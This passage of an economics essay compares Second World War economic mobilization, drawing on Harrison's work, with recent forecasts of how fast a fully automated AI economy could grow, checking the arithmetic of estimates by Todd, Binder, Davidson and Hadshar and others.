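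The Soviet Union had no such margin, because in 1942 its output was only about two-thirds of Germany's and most of the German army was fighting on its territory. Harrison's overview points out that if Germany had mobilized 60 percent of its output and the Soviet Union only 30, Germany would have won in the east. By contrast, the Italian and Japanese economies were so small compared with those of Britain and the United States that the exact share they mobilized made little difference to the result.

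A low burden is good evidence of low capacity only if a country had strong reasons to spend more. Italy in 1943 meets this condition because it was losing the war on its own soil, but the United States does not. The first-year shift is a better measure of capacity than the peak because every country in the sample had just entered a major war or a new phase of one. Even so, some were in much greater danger than others.

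### Why the Soviet economy did not break up

Size helped the Soviet Union, which was nearly self-sufficient in food, fuel and metal ores. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Russian Empire and China were also large. Harrison also credits prewar rearmament, Allied aid and the popular resistance that German brutality provoked.

The difference he stresses most is control of food. In the First World War, peasants fed themselves and their animals before selling anything, and when there was nothing to buy they withheld their grain and the countryside stopped feeding the towns. Soviet leaders collectivized the farms partly to prevent this from happening again. Collectivization did great damage to agriculture and contributed to a famine in the early 1930s that killed millions, but it meant that in the Second World War the state took its share first and peasants could no longer withhold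 grain.

Compulsion removed only some of the limits that poverty imposed. Harrison's tests show that the Soviet Union put no more of its people into uniform than its income and position would suggest, because farming still needed so many workers. But it was exceptional in equipping them, producing about as many weapons per soldier for its ground and air forces as countries with two or three times its income.

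In 2005 Harrison proposed a simple model of why such an economy might hold together or collapse. Citizens choose whether to work for the war effort or serve themselves. He calls the first group mice and the second rats. Rats steal food and supplies, and if they expect defeat, they also seize land or equipment in the hope that the enemy will let them keep it.

When few people steal from the war effort, theft becomes less rewarding as more people try it, because there is less to take and the state punishes more thieves. The number of thieves then settles at a low level. But each new thief also weakens the war effort and makes defeat more likely. Beyond a certain number, defeat is likely enough that people gain more by stealing than by working for victory, so more of them steal until the war effort collapses. A rich country with a weak enemy is far from this point. Harrison thinks the Soviet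 Union was close to it in 1942.

There were signs of the behavior Harrison describes. Crowds looted Moscow in October 1941 when they thought Stalin had fled, and some collective farmers secretly agreed how to divide the fields before the Germans arrived. Stalin made defection more dangerous by having deserters shot and punishing the families of soldiers who surrendered. Hitler made it less attractive by offering most Russians nothing. In the north Caucasus, where the Germans allowed some farmers to leave the collectives, more people collaborated. Allied aid worth 5 percent of GNP raised the rewards of staying loyal. The model shows how such modest changes could have been decisive, but he could not measure the payoffs, so it remains an illustration.

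Broadberry and Harrison were partly answering Richard Overy, who had objected that Harrison's emphasis on resources left no room for morale, politics and organization. They reply that these things mostly adjusted during a war, because defeats shocked governments into improving their armies and administrations, and rich countries had the time and resources to do so. In his 2005 article, Harrison accepts Overy's point for the eastern front, where neither side had a clear advantage in resources.

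### Holding the economy together

Harrison's overview concludes that detailed controls mattered less than the ability to "maintain economic integration under intense stress", which means keeping food, fuel and materials moving from producers to the people who needed them. Italy and Japan failed at this because they depended on imports that the Allies cut off, and planning could not replace the missing coal and oil. Britain also depended on imports, but it kept its sea routes open.

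Germany and the United States made similar planning errors with different consequences, which supports this conclusion. In June 1917 the German interior minister, Karl Helfferich, complained that the army's production program had left factories unfinished or idle for lack of coal and workers. In March 1942 American officers warned of tanks without guns and plants without materials. The German errors added to an existing decline, while the American errors wasted some resources during a boom.

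Controls still helped keep these economies running, since without British rationing or Soviet grain collection many war workers would have gone hungrier. A government could do without a detailed plan for every factory, at least for a year or two, as the Soviet Union and the United States both did in 1942, but neither could have multiplied its weapons output if food had stopped reaching the towns.

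## The precedent in forecasts of automated growth, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several writers on AI have tried to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by the researcher Damon Binder. People closer to AI development tend to expect far more. Binder's example is Carl Shulman, a researcher who gave long interviews on the subject in 2023 and 2024. Binder thinks the two sides disagree mainly about whether full automation will happen, and much less about what would follow if it did.

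These forecasts mostly mention the war in passing, as evidence that factories can change what they make. None of those discussed here uses the wartime shares of national output, though several depend on how much of its output an economy can put into growth.

### Robots from car factories

In January 2025, Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimated how long it would take to make humanoid robots in very large numbers once they could do many physical jobs. Todd mentioned the war only to say that car companies had switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". He said that little in his estimate would be new to people who had followed Shulman's work.

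The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, they weigh 135 billion kilograms, while a robot weighs about 80. If converted factories could produce half as much weight in robots as they now do in cars, they would make

135 billion × 0.5 / 80 = 0.84 billion robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry could reach that "perhaps in under five years", from perhaps 10,000 a year in early 2025. He expects it to take much longer without the car factories. Even if production doubled every year, reaching a billion would take 17 years.

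The estimate assumes that making a kilogram of robot takes no more than twice the factory capacity of a kilogram of car. Todd's cost figures suggest it would take more. He assumes that a robot costs $100,000 now and that costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of production. After 17 doublings a robot would cost about $2,500, so making a billion a year would cost $2.5 trillion. He puts the cost of making a car at $10,000, so 90 million cars cost $0.9 trillion. The converted industry would therefore need almost three times its present resources to make a billion robots a year. With the resources it has, it could make about a third of a billion.

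The five-year figure has less support. It is consistent with how quickly American car makers converted to making aircraft during the war, but those aircraft had already been designed and tested.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, used the war more directly in a comment on Todd's estimate. After a quick look at some data, he thought that combat aircraft production had first grown tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled every year. He inferred that an all-out effort by people without superhuman AI might raise robot production about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years.

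The American figures given earlier allow a check.

| Output as a multiple of the year before | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aircraft | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 | – |
| Combat aircraft | – | – | – | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| All munitions | – | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Kokotajlo was roughly right about the first two years. Aircraft output grew sevenfold between 1940 and 1942, and munitions output thirteenfold. Output of combat aircraft may have grown faster than total aircraft output, because it started from a smaller base. He was also about right for 1943, but his estimate for 1944 was too high, when the services were ordering less.

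However, his forecast doesn't follow from these rates. If robot production grew tenfold in the first two years and then doubled annually, it would reach a billion a year after about 15 years. At the fastest annual growth rate in the aircraft row, it would take between 11 and 12 years. Todd replied that five straight years of tenfold growth sounded like a lot, and that the war economies had not quite managed it.

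Wartime growth rates may be the wrong precedent to use. Aircraft output could multiply because it began as a tiny part of a large industrial economy, and its growth slowed as it became a big part. Robot production would follow the same pattern. The number of robots an economy can make depends more on how much of its industry it can convert, as in Todd's calculation, than on how many it made the year before.

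Kokotajlo expected much faster growth if superhuman AI ran the effort and governments removed obstacles. He guessed that production might reach a billion robots a year within about a year, but wartime experience cannot be used to check this.

### Robots that build robots

Converting existing plants gives a one-time increase in output. For growth to continue, robots have to build more factories and more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, tried to estimate how quickly robots could do this with current physical technology and plentiful AI to direct them.

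One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output could become new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this estimate to about a year, mainly because AI could run factories better and machines can work at night.

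Their historical precedents are solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years. They do not discuss the war, but they do expect existing plants to switch to robots before many new plants are needed, and they refer readers to Todd for that step.

The one-year doubling time in *The Industrial Explosion* also assumes that nobody consumes anything the robots make. When a reader complained that its estimates were too slow, one of its two writers replied that some of the assumptions erred toward being too fast. People now consume about 80 percent of output and reinvest 20 percent. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

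The reinvestment share is the fraction of output used to build more productive capacity. By the same proportional rule, a doubling that takes one year at a share of 100 percent takes five years at 20 percent and about 2.2 years at 45 percent, which is close to the peak American military burden. If an automated economy could move from 20 to 45 percent as fast as the United States moved into war production, its growth rate would soon more than double.

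### The maximum growth rate

Value added is a crude guide to how many machines an economy can make, because most of what manufacturers produce cannot be used to build factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) instead uses input-output tables, which Harrison also used to count everyone who worked for the Soviet war effort. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950, with an error of a couple of percent. Military planners then paid for more tables because they wanted to know how quickly industry could switch back to making arms in a war with the Soviet Union.

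Suppose an economy has one industry, which makes a general-purpose machine. For each dollar of yearly output, it uses up 40 cents of its own product as materials, loses 10 cents to wear, and needs a dollar's worth of machines. The remaining 50 cents can all go into new machines, so the stock can grow by 50 percent a year. With many industries, the condition becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x lists the output of every industry, A gives the goods each one uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment and K the equipment each one needs. The maximum growth rate, or von Neumann's growth rate, is the highest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. Nothing is left over for consumption.

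*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves this for 398 American industries, using production methods from 2017 and replacing all workers with robots and computers.

| Maximum growth rate, per year | Labor free | Robots at $30,000 | Robots and computing ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Plants run around the clock | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

At a rate of 0.56 per year, output doubles in 1.2 years (0.69 / 0.56). Allowing for harder mining, a shift away from fossil fuels and the time it takes to build things lowers the rates in the middle column to 0.45 and 0.59.

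Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But the table shows that the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants kept running as they do now. Growth would still be very fast by any historical standard.

The series calls the second row "emergency" use and describes it as staffing every plant day and night, "as in wartime mobilization". The estimate draws on a government survey of how much factories could produce in a national emergency, and it allows for maintenance and cooling. Running existing plants longer raises the growth rate by about 40 percent, more than the saving from making labor free.

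### How long the changeover takes

The American economy could not grow at these rates immediately, because it has the wrong mix of output. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17 percent of output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent.

Binder first treats the changeover with a simple model. A new automated sector starts with nothing and reinvests everything it makes, so its capital grows at the rate g. The old economy, with output Y, also gives it a share s of that output every year. The sector's capital C therefore follows

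dC/dt = gC + sY, which gives C = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, the new sector matches the old economy when C = kY. Total output has then doubled, after

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s) years.

The table takes g as 0.56 and k as 3, roughly the present American ratio of capital to output.

| Share of existing output diverted, percent | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 20 | 45 |
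|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until output doubles | 13.3 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Raising the share 130-fold, from 0.1 to 13 percent, cuts the time by only about two-thirds, because the new sector soon does most of its own building. Raising it further, to the wartime level of 45 percent, cuts another 1.9 years.

Even the saving of 1.9 years assumes that the economy can divert 45 percent from the first day. If the share instead rose steadily from 13 to 45 percent over two years, about as fast as the American military burden did, output would double after 3.4 years and the saving would fall to 1.3 years.

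American private investment is about 18 percent of GDP, and about 13 percent of GDP goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Binder regards that 13 percent as about the most the old economy could contribute, because the rest of the economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, that cannot become part of a robot factory. On this view, the economy cannot reach a wartime share until the industries that make machines and buildings have grown.

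The value of k is probably too cautious. A sector that reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.56 a year must produce at least 56 cents of net output per dollar of capital, so it needs less than $1.80 of capital per dollar of output, not $3. With the lower figure, the doubling times are 3.9 years at 13 percent and 2.1 years at 45 percent.

The assumption that the new sector reinvests everything makes a bigger difference, in the other direction. If its owners or the government took half of its output for other purposes, its growth rate would fall to 0.28. With k back at 3 and a share of 13 percent, output would double after 7.2 years instead of 4.7. The reinvestment share matters much more in the comment on Davidson and Hadshar's estimate than in Binder's formula because the comment is about what the robot economy does with its own output, while s is only what the old economy contributes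 at the start.

### The version with 71 industries

The fuller model tracks 71 industries separately. More detailed tables exist, but they make the calculation too slow. At each moment, an imagined planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and new equipment can come only from the output left after supplying materials, replacing worn equipment and meeting consumption. The model assumes that consumption and trade stay as they are today.

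The planner's final goal has little effect on which industries to build up first. According to the turnpike theorem, the fastest way to reach a distant goal is usually to expand the fastest-growing mix of industries, then switch to producing the desired goods near the end, much as a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to take a highway.

Machinery and metal output double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses utilities to measure the size of the whole economy.

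| Years until energy output reaches | Labor free | Robots at $30,000 | Robots at $30,000, plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Later doublings come faster because the economy by then has the right industries. Binder summarizes the result as one doubling in about four years and a second about two years later.

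In the around-the-clock case, the reinvestment share passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. The shift in the first two years is larger than any of the four powers made in that time, except perhaps the Soviet Union, but civilian consumption doesn't fall. If people consume 80 out of 100 units today and go on consuming 80, a 60 percent share means total output has reached 200. The added investment comes out of growth, as the shift largely did in the wartime United States, though output there grew far less.

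Binder acknowledges that no real economy would hold consumption constant for that long, so he also limits the share of output that can be reinvested and adds a delay between paying for new capital and being able to use it. All these figures assume that plants run around the clock.

| Years until energy output doubles | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on reinvestment | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
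| At most 50 percent reinvested | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| At most 30 percent reinvested | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

With a half-year delay, raising the limit on reinvestment from 30 to 50 percent saves a year. Removing the limit saves only another two or three months, and Binder finds no gain from reinvesting more than about 70 percent. He explains that growth is then limited by how fast the economy can expand the industries that make machines and buildings. Part of the result comes from protecting consumption, which keeps the reinvested share below 70 percent for most of the first doubling whatever limit he sets. But his explanation seems right, because a limit of about 70 percent hardly delays the second doubling either, even though the share would otherwise be much higher then.

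The four war economies diverted 47 to 60 percent of output at home in their peak years. In this model, reinvesting that share would capture nearly all of the benefit, and shortening the delay would help more than raising the share further. Binder notes that most factories take one or two years to build, though the fastest take about six months, and he expects robot crews working day and night to build faster. The average delay is shorter than the construction time because builders pay for much of the material late in the project and machines can be delivered faster than buildings can be built.

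Converting old plant, the part of the war record that Todd relied on, makes surprisingly little difference in the model. Binder let the planner demolish existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts. Even when the planner could recover an unrealistically high proportion of the parts, energy output doubled only a few months sooner. Most existing capital makes things that people still want, and much of the capital that an automated economy would not need is housing.

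He also let people postpone buying durable goods, as Americans did with cars in 1942, and found a negligible effect. He assumes durables are less than 2 percent of consumption. In the official American accounts they are about a tenth of consumer spending, although that figure includes imports and retail markups. The effect might be noticeable with a share closer to the official one.

### Computer chips

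One reader of the series objected that the difficulty of doubling production of the most advanced computer chips every year might be the main limit on growth. The industry that makes these chips is small and very complicated, and its new plants take a long time to build. It is unclear whether a huge increase in spending could make up for that. The reader added that the limit might appear only after the fourth doubling.

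Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that if chip plants take longer to build, investors can start more of them at once. He acknowledged that he had not examined the question in detail and that one of his broader industry categories could hide a shortage. His estimate assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, growth could be much slower, though he expects costs to fall.

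The answer is persuasive for chips in general but weaker for the most advanced ones. Input-output tables average over all the plants in an industry, so in a model based on them, money spent on ordinary chips could buy advanced ones instead. American planners had the same problem when they could count total steel and still run short of a particular part. The tables don't show how fast the few firms that make the most advanced chips, or the machines for making them, could expand.

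Energy is a better-documented limit. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that if energy cost nothing, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### How much goes into AI now

All these results describe how fast an economy could grow if someone decided that it should. A note introducing a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, accepts that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible, but objects that they reveal very little about how likely it is.

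Binder argues that competition would push reinvestment up. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries that start out equal and can each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. Binder expects an arms race to raise reinvestment the most. He also describes how the expansion might start without one. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and underused factories would hire more people.

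AI investment is still a small share of output. At the start of 2026, the largest American technology companies planned to spend more than $600 billion on capital that year, mostly for data centers. This is about 2 percent of American GDP, though some is spent abroad and some is not for AI. At a share of 2 percent, Binder's formula gives a doubling about eight years after machines become able to do all the work.

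The United States also devoted 2 percent of its output to the military in 1940, two years before that share reached 31 percent. But present spending mostly pays for computing, so it would do less for an automated economy than its size suggests. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, data centers are 0.5 percent of output, while construction, machinery and metals make up half.

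## Where the wartime comparison holds and where it fails

To make an automated economy grow quickly, people would have to shift a large share of output away from consumption within a few years, as governments did during the war. But they would put that output to a different use, start from different industries, and probably have different reasons.

### Weapons and machines

Armies use up munitions, while new machines add to output in later years. Suppose a country has a net output of 100 a year, after replacing worn-out capital, and capital worth three times that output. If it spends 45 a year on a war for three years, it still produces 100 a year at the end. If it instead invests 45 percent of its output in additional capital each year, and machines do all the work, output grows by 45/300, or 15 percent, a year. After three years it is 100 × 1.15³, or about 152.

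| Output, with the amount left for consumption in brackets | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent goes to war | 100 (55) | 100 (55) | 100 (55) | 100 (55) |
| 45 percent invested, machines do all the work | 100 (55) | 115 (63) | 132 (73) | 152 (84) |
| 45 percent invested, people still do most of the work | 100 (55) | 104 (57) | 108 (60) | 112 (62) |

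The last row is based on the earlier assumption that 1 percent more capital adds about 0.3 percent to output, because there are too few workers to run the new machines. A country that invested on a wartime scale today would therefore gain little extra output.

With full automation, consumption would recover even if the country kept investing the same share of its output. If people consumed 80 before the change, they would consume more than that by the fourth year, with 45 percent of output still going to investment. This makes a large shift easier to sustain than in a war, when consumption stays low until the fighting stops.

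Some wartime spending added capacity. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff, 2016) cites an estimate that Americans spent $29 billion on manufacturing buildings and equipment during the war. That is about a tenth of what the war cost.

Wartime governments cut civilian investment as well as consumption. American households saved far more than usual, but the government borrowed much of that money and spent it on the war. The war is therefore good evidence that people can consume less than usual for several years, but it is not an example of a country raising its total saving and investing the extra in growth.

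### Industries to convert

The war economies had large metalworking industries, which could make weapons. New Politics' *The planning and politics of transformation* quotes a calculation that American munitions output in 1944 almost exactly matched what the country's share of world manufacturing in the late 1920s would have predicted. Output exceeded the prediction by a little in Britain, by more in Germany, and by far more in the Soviet Union. New Politics argues that the calculation understates how unusual the American effort was, because the country also closed down whole lines of civilian production and developed new products. Still, the calculation suggests that manufacturing capacity set the scale of what the United States could make.

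Modern rich countries mostly produce services. Machinery and primary metals make up less than 2 percent of American output, so the economy has little to convert at first. This makes rapid reallocation harder than it was in the Second World War.

Small industries can grow very quickly. American steel production only about doubled during the war, but magnesium production, which had been tiny, rose 72-fold by Rockoff's figures. Binder's model has the same pattern, with machinery growing much faster than electricity.

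Large projects were also built quickly when the government paid for them and removed legal obstacles. It awarded the first contracts for the Big Inch oil pipeline in July 1942, and oil was flowing by February 1943. The Justice Department had sued a group of oil and pipeline companies in December 1941, with possible penalties of $1.5 billion, but settled quickly when the companies said they could not build under that threat. Rockoff warns that nearly all of these projects used known technology, so they are weak evidence about projects that require new inventions. The early robot factories might require them.

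A country could also import the machines it lacked, as Britain imported much of what it needed in 1940. That would help that country but not the world as a whole.

### What to do with the old capital

Converting existing factories helped most when the new product resembled the old one. A factory that makes cars or farm machinery could probably make robots or their parts. But much of today's capital is housing, shops and offices. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, notes that an ordinary house plays no part in making or running computers and robots. Wartime governments had the same problem. They converted few houses but stopped building new ones, which freed construction workers and materials.

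As in wartime, an automated economy could put off replacing homes, hospitals and shops for a few years, since they last for decades, and use the builders elsewhere. This may be worth more than reusing buildings. It is a one-time gain, but it would not need to last long if output doubled within a few years.

Learning to make a new product should be easier in an automated economy. When a German aircraft plant changed products, its productivity fell until managers and workers had learned the new job. AI workers at one plant could copy what they had learned to every other plant, instead of each plant having to train new people. The plants would still need new tools, and some problems appear only when a factory starts up, so copying would shorten the delay but not remove it.

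### People, idle capacity and energy

By 1943 Britain was rationing labor rather than steel, because it could not increase its adult population. Robots remove that limit, which is the automated economy's largest advantage over the wartime one. They need energy and spare parts, but factories can make both.

The Soviet government diverted more output to the war than its people could bear, but it still had to keep enough of them alive to run the factories. Where machines do all the work, hunger no longer reduces output. A government could hold consumption lower for longer, and people would be protected from falling below subsistence only if they had political power or a legal claim to part of the output.

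Wartime growth in the United States also drew on idle workers and plants, which a modern economy at full employment lacks. Rockoff thinks this advantage is easily exaggerated. If people on government work programs are counted as employed, unemployment averaged 6 percent in 1941, about the same as in the country's postwar recessions. A busy factory may also be quicker to convert than a closed one, because its managers and workers are already there. Car executives, who wanted to keep making cars, made that argument before Pearl Harbor.

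Modern economies have some slack. The Kiel Institute estimated that if European governments raised defense spending from 2 to 3.5 percent of GDP, and mostly borrowed the money, GDP would grow by 0.9 to 1.5 percent. That growth would equal 60 to 100 percent of the extra spending. But the American shift to military spending in 1941–43 was about twenty times as large, and ordinary slack would run out long before a shift of that size was complete.

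Automation could create a new pool of idle workers. If AI learned to do office work before there were many robots, the people it replaced could build factories and power stations. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe a first phase in which AI directs human workers. The fall in American unemployment between 1940 and 1945 equaled about 14 percent of the 1940 labor force, a share that would be around 24 million people today. Many would need training, though AI could provide some of it, and some would be unwilling to move or do physical work.

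### How much owners would save

A government at war limits what people can consume, while in a private economy the owners of the machines would decide how much to reinvest. High returns give them a reason to save more. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that people who expect to be much richer soon also have a reason to spend more now.

Economists often study this choice by imagining one household that owns everything and plans ahead. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, took this approach, and Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the arithmetic. Each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 10 percent of the capital wears out. The growth the household chooses is

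growth = (output per dollar of capital − wear − impatience) / η = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18 percent a year,

where η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a low level now and a high level later. To grow at that rate, the household must invest 56 percent of output:

growth = share invested × output per dollar of capital − wear = 0.56 × 0.50 − 0.10 = 18 percent.

Replacing worn-out capital takes 20 percent of output in this example. The last column of the table excludes that 20 percent, so readers can compare it with the wartime shares of net output.

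| η | Growth, percent a year | Share of output invested, percent | Share of net output added to capital, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24 | 68 | 60 |
| 2 | 18 | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | 9 | 38 | 23 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 29 | 11 |

At their peaks, the four war economies took 47 to 60 percent of net output from their own production for the war. With η between 1.5 and 2, the household would choose to set aside about the same share without government direction. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses an η of 1.5, drawing on a review of 2,735 estimates in which the American average implies about 1.7.

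I don't put much weight on the exact share, because those estimates come from economies where returns change by a few percentage points. In this example capital returns 40 percent a year, and nobody has seen how people save at that rate.

A much lower share would be enough if machines were cheaper relative to what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth passes 30 percent a year once the saving rate exceeds

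(cost of an AI system that does one worker's job / $150,000)^0.7.

At the estimated cost of $15,000, the necessary rate is 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country. At $50,000, it would be 46 percent, close to the peak American military burden. Whether fast growth requires a wartime effort therefore depends on a cost that nobody can yet measure.

Total saving also depends on who receives the income. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek note that people who live on wages currently save less than people who live on capital. Automation moves income from the first group to the second, which should raise saving, unless most of the capital belongs to retired people who are spending it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that people who live on capital save more than people who live on wages.

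Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when income from machines can pay for further automation without workers' savings. Suppose, for illustration, that capital and AI earn 40 and their owners save half, while workers earn 60 and save a tenth. Owners then save 20 and workers save 6. If further automation costs 24 a year, it depends on workers' savings, so falling wages could leave it short of funds. Once owners earn 60, they save 30 and can pay for it alone. Edhan and Hellman show that a shift of income toward owners can bring this point closer even if it slightly reduces total output.

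Differences between owners also raise the average reinvestment rate over time. Trammell argues that whoever saves most will eventually own nearly everything. Suppose two groups start with equal capital, which would grow at a rate of 0.56 a year if they reinvested all their income. One group reinvests 80 percent and the other 20 percent, so the average is 50 percent at first. After five years, the first group owns 84 percent of the capital and the average is 71 percent, although neither group has changed its own rate.

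Households could start competing for wealth before full automation. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of the income from automated labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, which gives households an extra reason to save beforehand.

Saving could also fall, but probably not far enough to stop growth. Trammell and Korinek show that if technology keeps improving, growth keeps accelerating unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches runaway growth in a model where households choose their saving, because the saving rate stays above some minimum. These results concern the long run, so we cannot infer from them whether saving would jump within two years, as military spending did.

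### Other limits on growth

Economists' forecasts differ mostly because economists assume different things about what machines can do. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, consider modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by then. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the wider literature and finds the results extremely sensitive to assumptions.

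A common objection is that a few tasks will still need people. Binder replies that if people must do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. The war gives some reason for caution, because in 1940 and 1941 British factories often had enough workers but too few skilled ones, and training took time.

Another objection is that firms adopt new technology slowly. Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, supposes that potential output doubles every year and that actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap each year. Even so, actual output nearly triples in five years, while potential output reaches 32 times its starting level. But Cunningham takes the growth of potential output as given. Building the machines that raise potential output uses actual output, so slow adoption would slow the growth of both.

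Natural resources are a more lasting limit. In one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth under full automation is

growth = rate of technological progress / share of income that goes to natural resources.

With progress of 1 percent a year and a resource share of 5 percent, the economy eventually grows at 20 percent a year. Saving more would make the economy larger and help it reach that growth rate sooner, but would not raise the rate itself. If this version is right, a wartime level of reinvestment matters most in the early years.

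### Survival, profit and consent

The war governments had a motive that almost everyone understood. Rockoff concludes that the American record gives reason for optimism about rapid change in peacetime, but that the political consensus behind the mobilization was unique. Shifting output toward robot factories is harder because voters might not accept a similar cut in consumption to make those factories grow faster, particularly if other people owned them.

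Private returns could replace part of the wartime motive. Firms converted partly out of patriotism, but also because the government covered their costs, let them write off new plant quickly, and banned many of the civilian products they might have made instead. Investors in robot factories would have to bear the risk themselves, although the possible profits would be far larger.

Automated producers would also need customers. During the war the government bought the weapons, so producers didn't have to worry about demand. Imas argues in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that demand could weaken as income moves from workers to owners of capital, and proposes a public fund that would give everyone a stake in that capital. Such a fund would resemble Keynes's deferred pay in that people who consumed less now would own a claim on later output. Keynes's savers lost part of their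 claim to inflation, whereas shares in productive capital would rise in value with output.

People put up with wartime rationing partly because they expected the war to end. Fast reinvestment has no fixed end date, but this matters less than it seems because consumption recovers as output grows. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. If consumption fell from 80 percent of output to 50 percent, it would return to its old level in about 14 months. Recovery would take longer in practice because the economy would first need to build up the right industries.

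The best path for AI investment also doesn't have to begin with a jump. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a standard model of climate and the economy. In this model, the best share of output to invest in AI first falls, as new ideas become harder to find, and later rises, as automation spreads. Investment in AI can therefore wait until machines can do more of the work, whereas a country at war needs tanks the same year.

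### Whether rivalry would recreate the war

Binder expects rivalry between states to raise reinvestment and to defeat attempts to prevent it. If one country bans robots, production moves to another, which soon has a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly think regulation could prevent explosive growth only with lasting global coordination.

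Owners of capital can also put pressure on governments by investing elsewhere. Trammell considers an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, it will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade when returns are 5 percent a year, but after only a year when returns are 100 percent. Citizens who voted to consume more of the output could therefore lose their tax base quickly. Trammell adds that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does now, because growth would depend on saving. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in the same way.

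The experience of the 1930s suggests that countries do not always respond promptly when a rival mobilizes. Germany spent 23 percent of its output on the military in 1939, while the United States spent 1 percent. Harrison notes that the western Allies mobilized only once they saw war as inevitable. German and Japanese leaders did not expect their enemies to mobilize so vigorously. A country that waited as long in a race between automated economies might never catch up. That risk would give it a reason to move sooner, but would not guarantee that it did.

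Rivalry might also raise spending on weapons rather than on new capacity. Suppose a country can make 50 units of weapons a year, or reinvest everything and double its capacity annually. If it makes weapons for three years, it has 150 units. If it reinvests for two years and makes weapons in the third, it has 200, but it is unarmed until then. A government that fears an imminent attack will choose weapons, and growth will slow. Rivalry produces rapid reinvestment only if governments feel threatened enough to hold down consumption but safe enough to delay making weapons.

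Authoritarian governments might find it easier to reallocate output quickly. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such governments would have an advantage in expanding industry, even if they did not develop the AI first. The war offers some support for this, since the Soviet government cut consumption further than any democracy did. But the elected governments of Britain and the United States also shifted 30 to 40 percentage points of output to the war effort in two years.
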